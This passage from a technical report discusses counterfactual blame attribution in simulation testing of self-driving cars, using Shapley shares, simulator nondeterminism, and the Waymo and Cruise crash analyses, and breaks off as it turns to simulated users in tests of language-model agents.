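Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that changing the formula cannot remove this problem without giving up something else. No method can satisfy all four of these conditions:

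- The shares add up to everything the group could have improved.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
- An agent that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- An agent's share never rises when it adopts a policy that performs at least as well, given what the others do.

They also tested this in a simulation in which one agent could override another's moves. Under the Shapley value, the overriding agent's blame was not lowest when it had an accurate model of its partner and acted on that model. They propose average participation, which calculates how much each group could have improved the result and divides that amount equally among the members that can make a difference. This method meets a weaker version of the last condition, but it distributes less blame in total, especially when several agents would have had to change together. Blaming each agent for what it could have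 improved alone meets the last condition in full, but the total blame can then exceed the avoidable harm.

### What the shares leave out

Niu and colleagues scale their shares to sum to 1, which makes agents easy to rank but hides how much of the risk was avoidable. Scaled this way, the snow shares of 0.64 and 0.24 become 0.73 and 0.27, and the unavoidable 0.12 disappears. If S were the only agent that could have made a difference, and could only have cut the risk from 100% to 99%, its scaled share would still be 1. Reporting the unscaled shares as well would solve this.

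The assumption that everyone outside the group acts as safely as possible is harder to replace. With it, the tester doesn't have to guess what B would have done, and B can't escape responsibility by claiming that S would have crashed anyway. But it can hide S's mistakes when B has a second attack ready, as in the earlier red-light case. B's strategy guarantees a crash by itself. If a careful B could still have avoided a crash after S ran the light, then S's action doesn't guarantee one, so B's share is 1 and S's is 0.

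None of these Shapley calculations includes right of way. The motorcycle in the U-turn crash gets the same share as the car that turned across its path, because either could have stopped. In the snow example, changing which car had priority would not change the shares. The methods' defenders mostly accept this limit. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, and Niu and colleagues leave law and convention to future work. George and colleagues argue that causal responsibility is a precondition for blame and liability, so it makes sense to measure it first and have experts review the high-scoring cases. A tester could follow that advice by checking right of way separately.

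There is also a philosophical objection to dividing responsibility at all. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a particular fraction of it. In the 20 m cut-in, for example, each car's action was necessary, and the figure of 0.5 comes from the rule that equal contributors get equal shares, not from measuring anything in the crash.

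### The number of groups

With n agents there are 2ⁿ groups, so two cars have four, ten have 1,024 and twenty have about a million. Each group requires a search for the safest behaviour of everyone outside it, which takes more than one run of the simulator. In the experiment by Niu and colleagues, analysing the crash with three vehicles took about 30 times as long as the longer of the two analyses with two vehicles.

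There are two shortcuts for calculating each vehicle's share of responsibility. The first ignores vehicles far from the crash, and the resulting error has a proven limit if influence fades quickly with distance. The second keeps only the vehicles that could have made the crash less likely by changing one of their own actions while the others did what they did. This takes far less time, but it would discard both S and B when they hit the motorcycle at once, because neither could have saved it alone. A tester should use this shortcut only after checking for such cases.

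### Shares in a pass-or-fail test

Setting a threshold on shares, such as failing S whenever its share is 0.5 or more, is a poor way to reach a verdict. In the 20 m cut-in, S's share is 0.5 whether it reacts in 1.2 s, barely too late, or never reacts. If the crash also required a mistake by a third car, each car's share would be 1/3 and S would pass with the same slow reaction, so test designers could improve S's results just by adding more careless drivers.

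Shares are more useful for sorting crashes. If S's share is 0 in a crash with no backup attack, S couldn't have helped prevent it by taking any alternative in the model, so the tester can look at other crashes first. For the rest, the unscaled share shows roughly how much risk S's decisions added. The average share over a fixed set of runs can also help compare two versions of S, as long as the tester also reports the number of crashes, because the average can rise while crashes fall.

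The legal rule of joint and several liability is a better guide to the verdict than a percentage. Where the rule applies, an injured person can recover full damages from any one responsible party, who can then seek contributions from the others. Similarly, a tester can count an avoidable crash fully against S and use the shares of responsibility only to decide what to fix first.

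## Can a simulator show what would have happened?

Finding causes and dividing responsibility both depend on counterfactual runs. If S brakes sooner in the second run and misses B, the tester concludes that the late braking caused the crash. That conclusion is justified only if the second run would have matched the first with S's braking unchanged.

### From recording to comparison

A counterfactual run needs the same starting state, the same random draws and the same outside conditions, such as weather, with one change. A tester can produce it in five steps:

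1. Record the position and speed of every vehicle, whatever each agent remembers, the settings and the random draws. Default logs may omit some of this. CARLA, for example, does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place on the map, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025).
2. Restore the state from just before the action in question.
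3. Intervene, for instance by changing S's delay from 1.5 s to 1 s.
4. Continue with the same random draws, while the other agents either repeat their actions or respond, as the tester has decided in advance.
5. Compare the two runs.

The tester should also do a control run that skips the third step and so changes nothing. If the control run still differs from the original, a difference in the counterfactual run may not be due to S's braking.

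The random draws also have to go to the right agents. Suppose all agents take their random numbers from one shared sequence. If S brakes sooner and its software uses one extra number, every later number is used for a different purpose, and B might hesitate when it did not before. The equations that Triantafyllou and colleagues use prevent this by giving each variable its own draw at each time step. A simulator can do the same by giving each agent a separate sequence.

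### Same probabilities, different answers

Knowing the probability of every event may not be enough to work out what would have happened in one run. Suppose that in a scene with some randomness, S crashes with probability 0.6 if it brakes after 1.5 s and 0.3 if it brakes after 1 s. Let u be a random number between 0 and 1. Both of these invented models give the right probabilities:

| | S brakes after 1.5 s | S brakes after 1 s |
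|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Crash if u is below 0.6 | Crash if u is below 0.3 |
| Model 2 | Crash if u is below 0.6 | Crash if u is above 0.7 |

S braked after 1.5 s and crashed, so u was below 0.6. Under model 1, braking sooner would have prevented half of such crashes, but under model 2 it would have prevented all of them. The probability of necessity for S's delay is therefore 0.5 or 1, depending on the model. Both models produce the same crash rates, so measuring those rates over more runs cannot show which model is right. Model 2 also implies that braking sooner sometimes causes a crash. If the tester can rule that out, only model 1 remains, and the probability of necessity is 0.5.

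The problem is harder with more than two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019) give an example with four outcomes in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. The table uses their probabilities, with B's possible actions added for illustration.

| What B does next | Probability if S brakes late | Probability if S brakes sooner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
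| Keeps its speed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Brakes | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Returns to its lane | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

A program can choose B's action by drawing a random number u and going down a list of possible actions, adding up their probabilities until the total exceeds u. Suppose S braked late and B kept its speed, so u was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the same u, B would have braked if S had braked sooner. If the programmer had put "returns to its lane" above "brakes", all the probabilities would be the same, but B would have returned to its lane instead. The order of the list could therefore determine whether S crashes in the counterfactual run.

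It would be odd for B to switch from keeping its speed to braking, since S's earlier braking makes B less likely to brake and no less likely to keep its speed. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened, outcome j could have happened instead only if:

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

Here p is an outcome's probability in the original run, and p′ is its probability after the change. In the example, B could only have kept its speed or returned to its lane.

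Their Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It gives each outcome j its own random number, gⱼ = −ln(−ln uⱼ), where uⱼ is a separate draw between 0 and 1. The outcome with the highest ln pⱼ + gⱼ happens. In the counterfactual run, every gⱼ stays the same and p′ replaces p, so another outcome can replace the original one only if its ratio p′ⱼ/pⱼ is larger. If the tester knows only that B kept its speed, the model gives a probability of 0.77 that B would have done so again and 0.23 that it would have returned to its lane. If the simulator recorded the values of gⱼ, the tester can work out which of the two B would have done.

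Counterfactual stability is a reasonable assumption, though Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can confirm it. A tester who builds simulated drivers this way at least gets verdicts that do not depend on the order of a list. Triantafyllou and colleagues used the Gumbel-max model in their card-game experiment for the same reason, to exclude one kind of unintuitive answer.

### Identical snapshots that continued differently

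Restoring a saved state can fail without any visible error. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this in AgentCE-Bench, a test environment for software agents where tools can fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions instead of a language model, so any differences had to come from the environment or the method of restoring it.

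They saved snapshots of 24 states and checked that the restored copies matched the originals byte for byte. They then continued each copy in a new process with the same random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random numbers. The table shows how many of the 24 states had continuations that differed.

| Comparison | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
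| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| A restored copy with the original run | 9 | 20 |
| The same, after also restoring the position in the random sequence | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots did not include the original run's position in its random number sequence. If that run had already used 30 random numbers, its next tool call would use the 31st, but a restored copy would start again with the first. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so they agreed perfectly with one another. Only a comparison with the original run, or with a run that repeated all the earlier steps, could reveal the fault.

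In a driving test, this fault could make B hesitate in every restored copy, although it did not hesitate in the original. The tester might then repeat the run five times with S braking sooner, see no crash, and conclude that S's braking prevented the crash when B's hesitation did. The tester would discover the mistake from the control run.

The tester should compare the whole control run with the original, not just the outcomes. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final grade was the same under every condition because the script retried failed calls until they worked. The experiment used no language model, so it cannot show how often such a fault would change the behaviour of a model-driven agent.

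They found a different problem when restoring AppWorld, an environment of simulated apps. Copying the saved database files back had no effect, though the program reported no error, until they also reset the databases held in memory.

### Driving simulators that do not repeat themselves

Saving the random sequence lets a simulator repeat only the random choices drawn from that sequence. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) distinguishes random choices in an algorithm from variation in the computing infrastructure, which a seed does not control.

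Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues measured such variation in CARLA, which runs on a video-game engine, in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes at a T-junction and repeated each of six scenarios 1,000 times. They considered a variation of up to 1 cm acceptable. The table shows the largest standard deviation in any road user's position.

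| Scenario | Largest variation |
|---|---|
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Less than a trillionth of a metre |
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian, with another car nearby | 59 cm |

Variation increased after collisions and when the computer was using more than about 75% of its capacity. Chance and colleagues suspect that the order in which the computer carries out parallel calculations is a major reason. When they excluded periods of heavy computer load and everything after a collision, the largest variation was 0.98 cm. In the last scenario in the table, the car that was not in the collision began to vary too, 5 s after the impact.

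They therefore suggest ending a test at the first collision. That suits the cut-in but not accidents in which the important decision comes after the collision, such as the one in San Francisco, where a robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her. A simulator with this weakness could help show whether the impact was avoidable, but would be less reliable on the dragging.

Large deviations can also be rare enough to miss. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were almost identical, while three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, there is a 74% chance that 100 repeats would show no such deviation.

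In more recent tests where a driving system controlled the car, variation between runs often changed the result. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a driving system called TransFuser++ on 220 short routes in a newer version of CARLA (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*). In 43.6% of the scenarios, the tests were "flaky", meaning that repeats with the same scenario and driving system gave different results. The rule against hitting other vehicles was among the most affected.

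In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. Osikowicz and colleagues also used a different driving system and different scenarios there, so the difference can't be attributed to the simulators alone. Still, the result shows that highly repeatable tests are possible.

The driving system can also add variation. Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, has separate modules for tasks such as perception, prediction and planning, which run in parallel and exchange messages. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but its input changes when a message arrives slightly later. Among 6,158 scenarios, they found 187 in which collisions occurred in some repeats but not others.

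They solve this by rebuilding the planning module's inputs from the recorded messages, so that a tester can repeat the exact decision that led to a crash. These smaller tests detected the same 658 collision failures as the full simulations, and did so every time. A tester could use them to check whether a corrected planner would have decided differently at that moment, but would still need a full simulation to see what the traffic would have done next.

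Some researchers discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with 1% to 5% of its tests. This could hurt attribution, since a crash that happens only sometimes may be one that slightly better driving would have prevented. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead proposes running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. That should reduce random disagreement, but the simulators could still share an error, as the five restored snapshots did.

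### Small differences in long runs

Small differences matter more the longer a run lasts. If the distance between two runs doubled every second, a difference of 1 mm would grow to about 1 m in 10 s. A car that reaches a junction slightly later might then miss a gap that it took in the original run, which would change the traffic from then on. In CARLA, Osikowicz and colleagues found a high level of variation within the first 10 s.

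The 20 m cut-in is much less sensitive because it lasts only about 2 s. The largest variation that Chance and colleagues measured without a collision was 7 cm. S approaches B at 10 m/s, so a variation of 7 cm has the same effect as changing S's delay by 0.007 s. S reacted about 0.33 s too late to avoid the crash, so variation of this size would not change the verdict. If S had reacted after 1.17 s, right at the limit, it could have determined whether S crashed.

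Starting the counterfactual run as late as possible keeps such differences small, but a run that starts late also repeats any earlier mistakes, such as ignoring B's indicator. The tester could try several starting points and do a control run from each. The earliest starting point whose control run still reproduces the crash lets the tester examine the most of S's driving.

### How many repeats does a verdict need?

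If the control run does not reliably reproduce the crash, the tester has to compare crash rates. In one scenario that Huai and colleagues ran 20 times, Apollo's car sometimes turned left from a straight-only lane, cut off a waiting car and hit it. Apollo avoided the collision in 16 of those runs.

Four crashes in 20 runs suggest a crash rate of 20%, but the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, has these limits:

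[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With a measured rate p of 0.2, n = 20 runs and z = 1.96, the limits are (0.296 ± 0.200)/1.192, or 8% and 42%.

Suppose the developers change the planner and see no crashes in another 20 runs. The interval for the new version is 0% to 16%, which overlaps the interval for the old one. If the change had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 11% of the time. With 100 runs of each version and the same measured rates, the intervals would be 13% to 29% and 0% to 4%, and the tester could be confident that the change had helped.

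Those rates are evidence that the change lowers the risk of a crash from this starting point. They do not prove that it would have prevented the recorded crash, because the tester cannot repeat the conditions that produced it. But Tian and Pearl's limits on the probability of necessity give a minimum share of such crashes for which the old planner's behaviour was necessary. At the least favourable ends of the two intervals, an original rate of 13.3% and a new rate of 3.7%, that minimum is 1 − 0.037/0.133, or 72%.

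The missing random draws matter least when the alternative is safe under almost any draw. If S avoided the crash in all of 1,000 runs with a shorter delay, the tester could be 95% confident that the risk of a crash with that delay was below 0.3%. That would be good grounds for saying that the shorter delay would have prevented the recorded crash too.

If a simulation's agents use a language model on someone else's servers, we may never be able to make more than probabilistic claims about what would have happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such service, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a model server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched.

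### Two ways to analyse a recorded crash

Some tools look for causes without running a counterfactual at all. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, describe a program that examines recordings of crashes involving Apollo. It first discards the parts that have nothing to do with the accident, which removed 62% of the recorded material in their tests while keeping 94% of the critical moments. For each critical moment that remains, it then checks:

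- whether Apollo decided that it could ignore the other vehicle;
- whether the path it predicted for that vehicle matches the one the vehicle went on to take;
- whether a decision such as overtaking or yielding led to a conflict;
- whether the planned speed left enough room;
- whether the car followed its own plan.

ACAV found at least one causal event in 103 of 110 simulated crashes. In all 103, these events included the car going out of control, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the rain or snow in every scenario. A recording cannot show whether the car would still have crashed if it had stayed under control. To find out, a tester would have to rerun the scenario on a dry road.

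The researchers also put known faults into Apollo and analysed 1,206 of the resulting crashes. They treated the event that lasted longest as the main cause. That event matched the fault in 96.44% of crashes with a prediction fault and 85.73% of those with a planning fault. This is good evidence that ACAV can recognise a fault, but it does not show whether the crashes would have happened without the fault.

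The 110 crashes also don't include 21 others in which Apollo's car had already stopped at its destination or another vehicle hit it from behind. ACAV may not work well on such rear-end crashes, the type that drew attention to the braking defect in Zoox's cars.

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) use counterfactual runs in *ROCAS*. Their program reproduces a crash in a simulator, then looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, leaving the driving system alone. It then restores the surroundings and looks for the smallest change to the driving system's settings that prevents the accident without altering the car's path beforehand.

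In one example, a car stops abruptly in a roundabout with a red truck ahead. Its software estimates a probability of about 0.2 that it needs to brake, apparently because part of the truck looks like a red traffic light, and it brakes hard whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.1. Removing the truck or raising the threshold to 0.5 prevents the stop, but raising the maximum speed makes no difference. The truck and the threshold are therefore both but-for causes, but the developers can correct only the threshold. They would still have to check that a car with the higher threshold stops at real red lights.

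Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 accidents of 12 types and report that it can identify the setting responsible for each accident. Apollo has more than 1,100 settings, so trying them all would take too long. ROCAS compares the messages sent between modules in the run that crashed with those in the run that didn't, finds the module where they first differ, and searches only that module's settings.

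### Would real traffic have reacted like that?

A simulator can repeat a run perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened on a real road. In a medical example, Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, then built a model from the records, leaving out blood glucose and diabetes. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under a new treatment policy.

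The new policy was in fact worse than the original treatment. In one case, it would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, which the model could not detect. A traffic model that omits something drivers respond to, such as indicators, could produce an equally confident but wrong prediction about B.

Learned traffic models have become better at avoiding obviously unrealistic collisions. In the ReactSim-Bench tests described earlier, vehicles controlled by most of these models hit the automated car far less often than replayed vehicles did, but still in about one of every four to seven scenarios. One model did much worse than the others, so the choice of model matters a lot.

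A simulated driver can also avoid collisions without driving like a person. If simulated drivers yield more readily than real ones, S's mistakes will seem harmless in a counterfactual run, because B will compensate for them. If they yield too rarely, S will seem to cause crashes that a real driver would have prevented. A tester can repeat the run with several traffic models and check whether the verdict changes.

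The realism of the simulated B matters more when B has longer to react. In the original 20 m cut-in, B has no time to respond to S's braking, so even a perfect model of B's driver would change little. If the tester has S slow down 3 s before the lane change, when B starts to signal, B has time to move over sooner, wait or change its mind. The verdict then depends heavily on whether the simulated B chooses as a real driver would.

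## What have counterfactual replays of real crashes shown?

In a replay of a real crash, the tester knows that someone actually ran the red light or pulled out, but still has to decide when the replay should start and which driver should replace the original one. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published replays of fatal crashes involving human drivers and has used a simulated human driver to defend one of its own cars.

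### Waymo's system in both roles

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded crashes with missing records, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and vehicles unlike Waymo's cars, such as motorcycles and trucks, which left 72 crashes. An outside engineering firm reconstructed these from police reports, photographs and other records. Its experts did not know the purpose of the work or that Waymo would run the simulations.

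In each crash, the researchers identified an initiator, who made the first unexpected move, and usually a responder, who had to react to it. These labels don't indicate fault or right of way. The researchers then replaced the initiator or the responder with Waymo's driving system. They did 91 runs in total, including two for each of the 19 crashes in which they could replace each driver in turn.

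| Role of Waymo's system | Runs | Crash avoided | Milder crash | Same crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes a crash in which Waymo's system was simulated in each role, initiator and responder. In the real crash, the initiator sped through a red light. As the initiator, Waymo's system kept to the speed limit and stopped at the light. As the responder, it had a green light, but it predicted that the speeding car would not stop and slowed down until that car had passed. Replacing either driver with Waymo's system was therefore enough to prevent the crash in simulation.

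Most of the initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a safe gap, and Waymo's system avoided their crashes by obeying ordinary rules, so its perfect result in that role is less impressive than it looks. Scanlon and colleagues also point out that an automated system may start kinds of crashes that human drivers do not, and these would not appear in a set of human crashes.

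The responder runs matter more for deciding whether to excuse a system. In all 39 crashes, someone else made the first unexpected move. A tester who excused S for that reason would ignore all 39, even though Waymo's system avoided 32 of them. In those 32, the initiator's behaviour was not sufficient for the crash if the range of responses considered includes what Waymo's system did.

In the three crashes that stayed the same, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. The car was waiting at a red light, starting to move after the light turned green, or driving at a constant speed. Unlike the recalled Zoox cars, it did not brake unexpectedly.

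In the four milder crashes, another vehicle turned left across the car's path:

| Other vehicle | Responder's impact speed: original driver | Responder's impact speed: Waymo's system | Estimated risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 43 mph | 35 mph | 48% → 37% |
| Car | 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% → 12% |
| Car | 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% → 0.7% |
| Car | 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% → 13% |

### Making the two cars meet again

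If Waymo's system took over from a speeding driver well before the crash and kept to the speed limit, it could avoid the crash just by reaching the crash site later than the driver did. The same coincidence of timing arose when S was speeding.

Scanlon and colleagues prevent this by working out when the other vehicle will cross the replaced car's path and placing Waymo's system so that both would reach the same spot at the same moment if Waymo's system drove normally and did not react. They start the run before the other vehicle comes within sensor range. The other vehicle then keeps to its course and never brakes, even if the real driver did.

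The adjusted run shows how well Waymo's system handles a conflict like the original one, but not what would have happened that day if the driver had kept to the speed limit. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some initiators may have turned only because of what the responder was doing, such as speeding. By making the cars meet again, the method can recreate a conflict that lawful driving would have prevented.

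They ran each case five times and counted the worst result. No case ended in a crash in some runs but not others, so the randomness that affects many driving simulators did not change these results. However, all five runs used the same reconstruction, and small errors in its speeds or positions could have changed the outcome of the closer cases.

The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic. Waymo's system avoided all ten crashes in which it had to respond to a pedestrian, but those runs did not account for other vehicles that might have hidden the pedestrian from view.

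### Comparison with an attentive human

Some of the original responders may have been distracted, so doing better than them is a fairly low standard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's system with the company's model of an attentive human driver in 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes, with the car in the responder role. They note that no real driver is as consistently attentive as this model.

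| | Waymo's system | Attentive-human model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

If another system had crashed in all 16 conflicts, it would be blamed for ten of the crashes when compared with the attentive human, and for 12 when compared with Waymo's system. The difference of two crashes is small, but the injury figures also favour Waymo's system.

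The later comparison appears to leave out most of the benefit found in the 2021 study. In that study, Waymo's system avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes without braking harder than about 5 m/s² or swerving sharply. It avoided the other 12 with an urgent manoeuvre, and it also took evasive action in the four milder crashes. The later comparison probably covers these same 16 cases, since the number matches. It shows who reacts better once an emergency has begun, but not whether an attentive human would also have eased off early enough to prevent the other 20 crashes.

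### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, moved quickly between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the Waymo car's path. The car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

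Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo says this difference demonstrates its system's "material safety benefit", but the post doesn't mention the school.

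If the only test is whether the driver in that model also crashes, the collision would not count against the car, because that driver does crash. But the model's driver also arrives at 17 mph, and one of the main disputes is whether a careful driver would have arrived at that speed.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the road-safety regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It says the SUV was also double-parked, but the NTSB places it in the queue. NHTSA is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they obey posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

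The posted limit at the crash site was 25 mph, according to the NTSB, but the site was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. A car travelling at 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 s. In a local news report, *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton suggests that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB's account does not give the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone. The car could have left that zone at 15 mph and gained 2 mph in about half a second.

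Neither investigation appears to have produced a final finding. The NTSB released its account on March 3, 2026, and said it had not yet determined the probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a November 9 Reuters story about a separate investigation, mentions the NHTSA case but reports no outcome.

### How much the approach speed matters

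The published speeds allow a rough calculation. If the Waymo car braked at 8 m/s² as soon as the girl appeared, it would have needed about 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A driver who braked equally hard from the same speed but hit her at 14 mph would have started braking only 1.2 m before the impact. A car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) covers the 2 m difference in about 0.26 s. On these assumptions, Waymo's claimed advantage comes from reacting roughly a quarter of a second sooner.

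Only the approach speed varies in the table. Those two reactions stay the same, and the girl appears 3.2 m ahead of the car in every row.

| Speed when she appears | Impact with the Waymo car's reaction | Impact with the slower human reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | None | None |
| 15 mph | None | 11 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |

The Waymo car would have stopped in time at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier. A human with the slower reaction would also have stopped in time if they had already slowed to 10 mph. These examples are only illustrative, because Waymo's post does not give the car's braking force or its distance from the girl when she appeared. They show that approaching a few miles per hour slower can matter more than reacting faster.

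Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, made the same objection without calculations. He argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the confusion of a school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, made a point in Waymo's favor. He said that its cars follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. The last row of the table supports him, since even an attentive human driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit the girl at almost full speed.

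Riggs compares the car's driving with how people often drive, while Koopman compares it with how a careful person would drive. Riggs's comparison is relevant to whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries. Koopman's is better for deciding whether the collision reveals a defect, because the car had just left a school at drop-off time, when children could be expected nearby. Waymo's own Chandler study also supports acting early, since most of the responder crashes that its system avoided never became emergencies.

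However, starting a replay early can let the car avoid the crash by luck. If the car had slowed down at the school, it would have been further back when the girl ran out, and she might have crossed safely in front of it. To judge the car's caution rather than its luck, a tester could use the Chandler method and adjust the timing so that she still appears the same distance ahead.

### An impact and a dragging in San Francisco

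On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then moved off again, dragging her underneath, according to Luu's notes on a law firm's report about the case. The crash involved two violations, which need separate replays.

| Change to what happened | Impact with the Cruise car | Dragging |
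|---|---|---|
| The human driver does not hit her | Prevented | Prevented |
| The Cruise car stays where it stopped | Not prevented | Prevented |

The human driver's action was a but-for cause of both the impact and the dragging, but it was not sufficient for the dragging, because the Cruise car could have stayed still.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the human driver hit her. Poor detection at that stage therefore does not explain why the Cruise car hit her.

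That finding also makes it important when the replay starts. Cruise's claim that the impact was unavoidable may be correct if the replay starts when she landed in front of the car. But the car was already tracking her, so a replay could also start earlier and test whether a careful driver would have slowed on seeing a pedestrian in the road ahead. If so, the impact was avoidable, even though the human driver also caused it.

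Exponent traced the dragging to three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. It therefore drove on when it should have made an emergency stop. Exponent also said that a human driver would have performed better.

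The counterfactual for the dragging is unusually simple. If the car had stayed still after it stopped, it could not have dragged anyone, so the replay can start from that point and doesn't need to predict how other drivers would react. The dragging should count against the car whatever a replay shows about the impact.

### Developers judging their own crashes

Waymo and Cruise both had a stake in the verdicts on their cars and controlled much of the evidence. The Chandler study reduced this problem by having outsiders reconstruct the crashes without knowing who the client was, and by counting only the worst of five simulation runs. But Waymo still supplied the simulator, the driving system and the rules for choosing cases.

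Waymo's post about the Santa Monica crash gives the result of its comparison with a human driver but not the calculation or the video, so outsiders cannot check the 14 mph figure or rerun the comparison from an earlier moment. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

In the Cruise case, some officials at first did not know about the dragging, so they could judge only the impact, which was easier to excuse. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

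Hiring outside reviewers does not fully solve the problem. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's response, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients (Smith, 2024, Stanford Center for Internet and Society). Its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but omitted those at General Motors. Koopman (2024) later published an independent analysis of the crash but had to rely mainly on Quinn Emanuel's report and a redacted version of Exponent's.

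A regulator can demand more. In a reply to NHTSA about Santa Monica, Waymo reproduces the agency's questions. They ask for the following:

- how Waymo determines the speed limit in a school zone;
- video from at least the last 30 s before contact;
- the paths that the car planned and those that it predicted for other road users;
- every simulation of the incident, including the measures and criteria that Waymo used.

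The girl got out of the fifth vehicle in a queue at the junction, so 30 seconds of video should include the car's turn into 24th Street. With that footage, NHTSA could start its own comparison at the turn, before the girl came into view, and choose how cautiously the reference driver approaches.

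## How are failures attributed when language-model agents are tested with simulated users and other agents?

Tests of language-model agents on customer-service work often use another language model to play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, the agent might have to exchange an order or cancel a flight. It has a policy document to follow and tools that read and change the company's records. The simulated customer has private instructions that specify its identity and goal. At the end, the benchmark compares the records with the correct result and fails the agent if they differ.

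A test that counts every failure against the agent may blame it for the simulated user's mistakes. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes a simulated airline customer whose instructions called for three checked bags. The customer asked for four, gave the wrong reservation details and left out a change of passenger. The agent did what the customer asked, so the records ended up wrong.

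### Customers who make the task impossible

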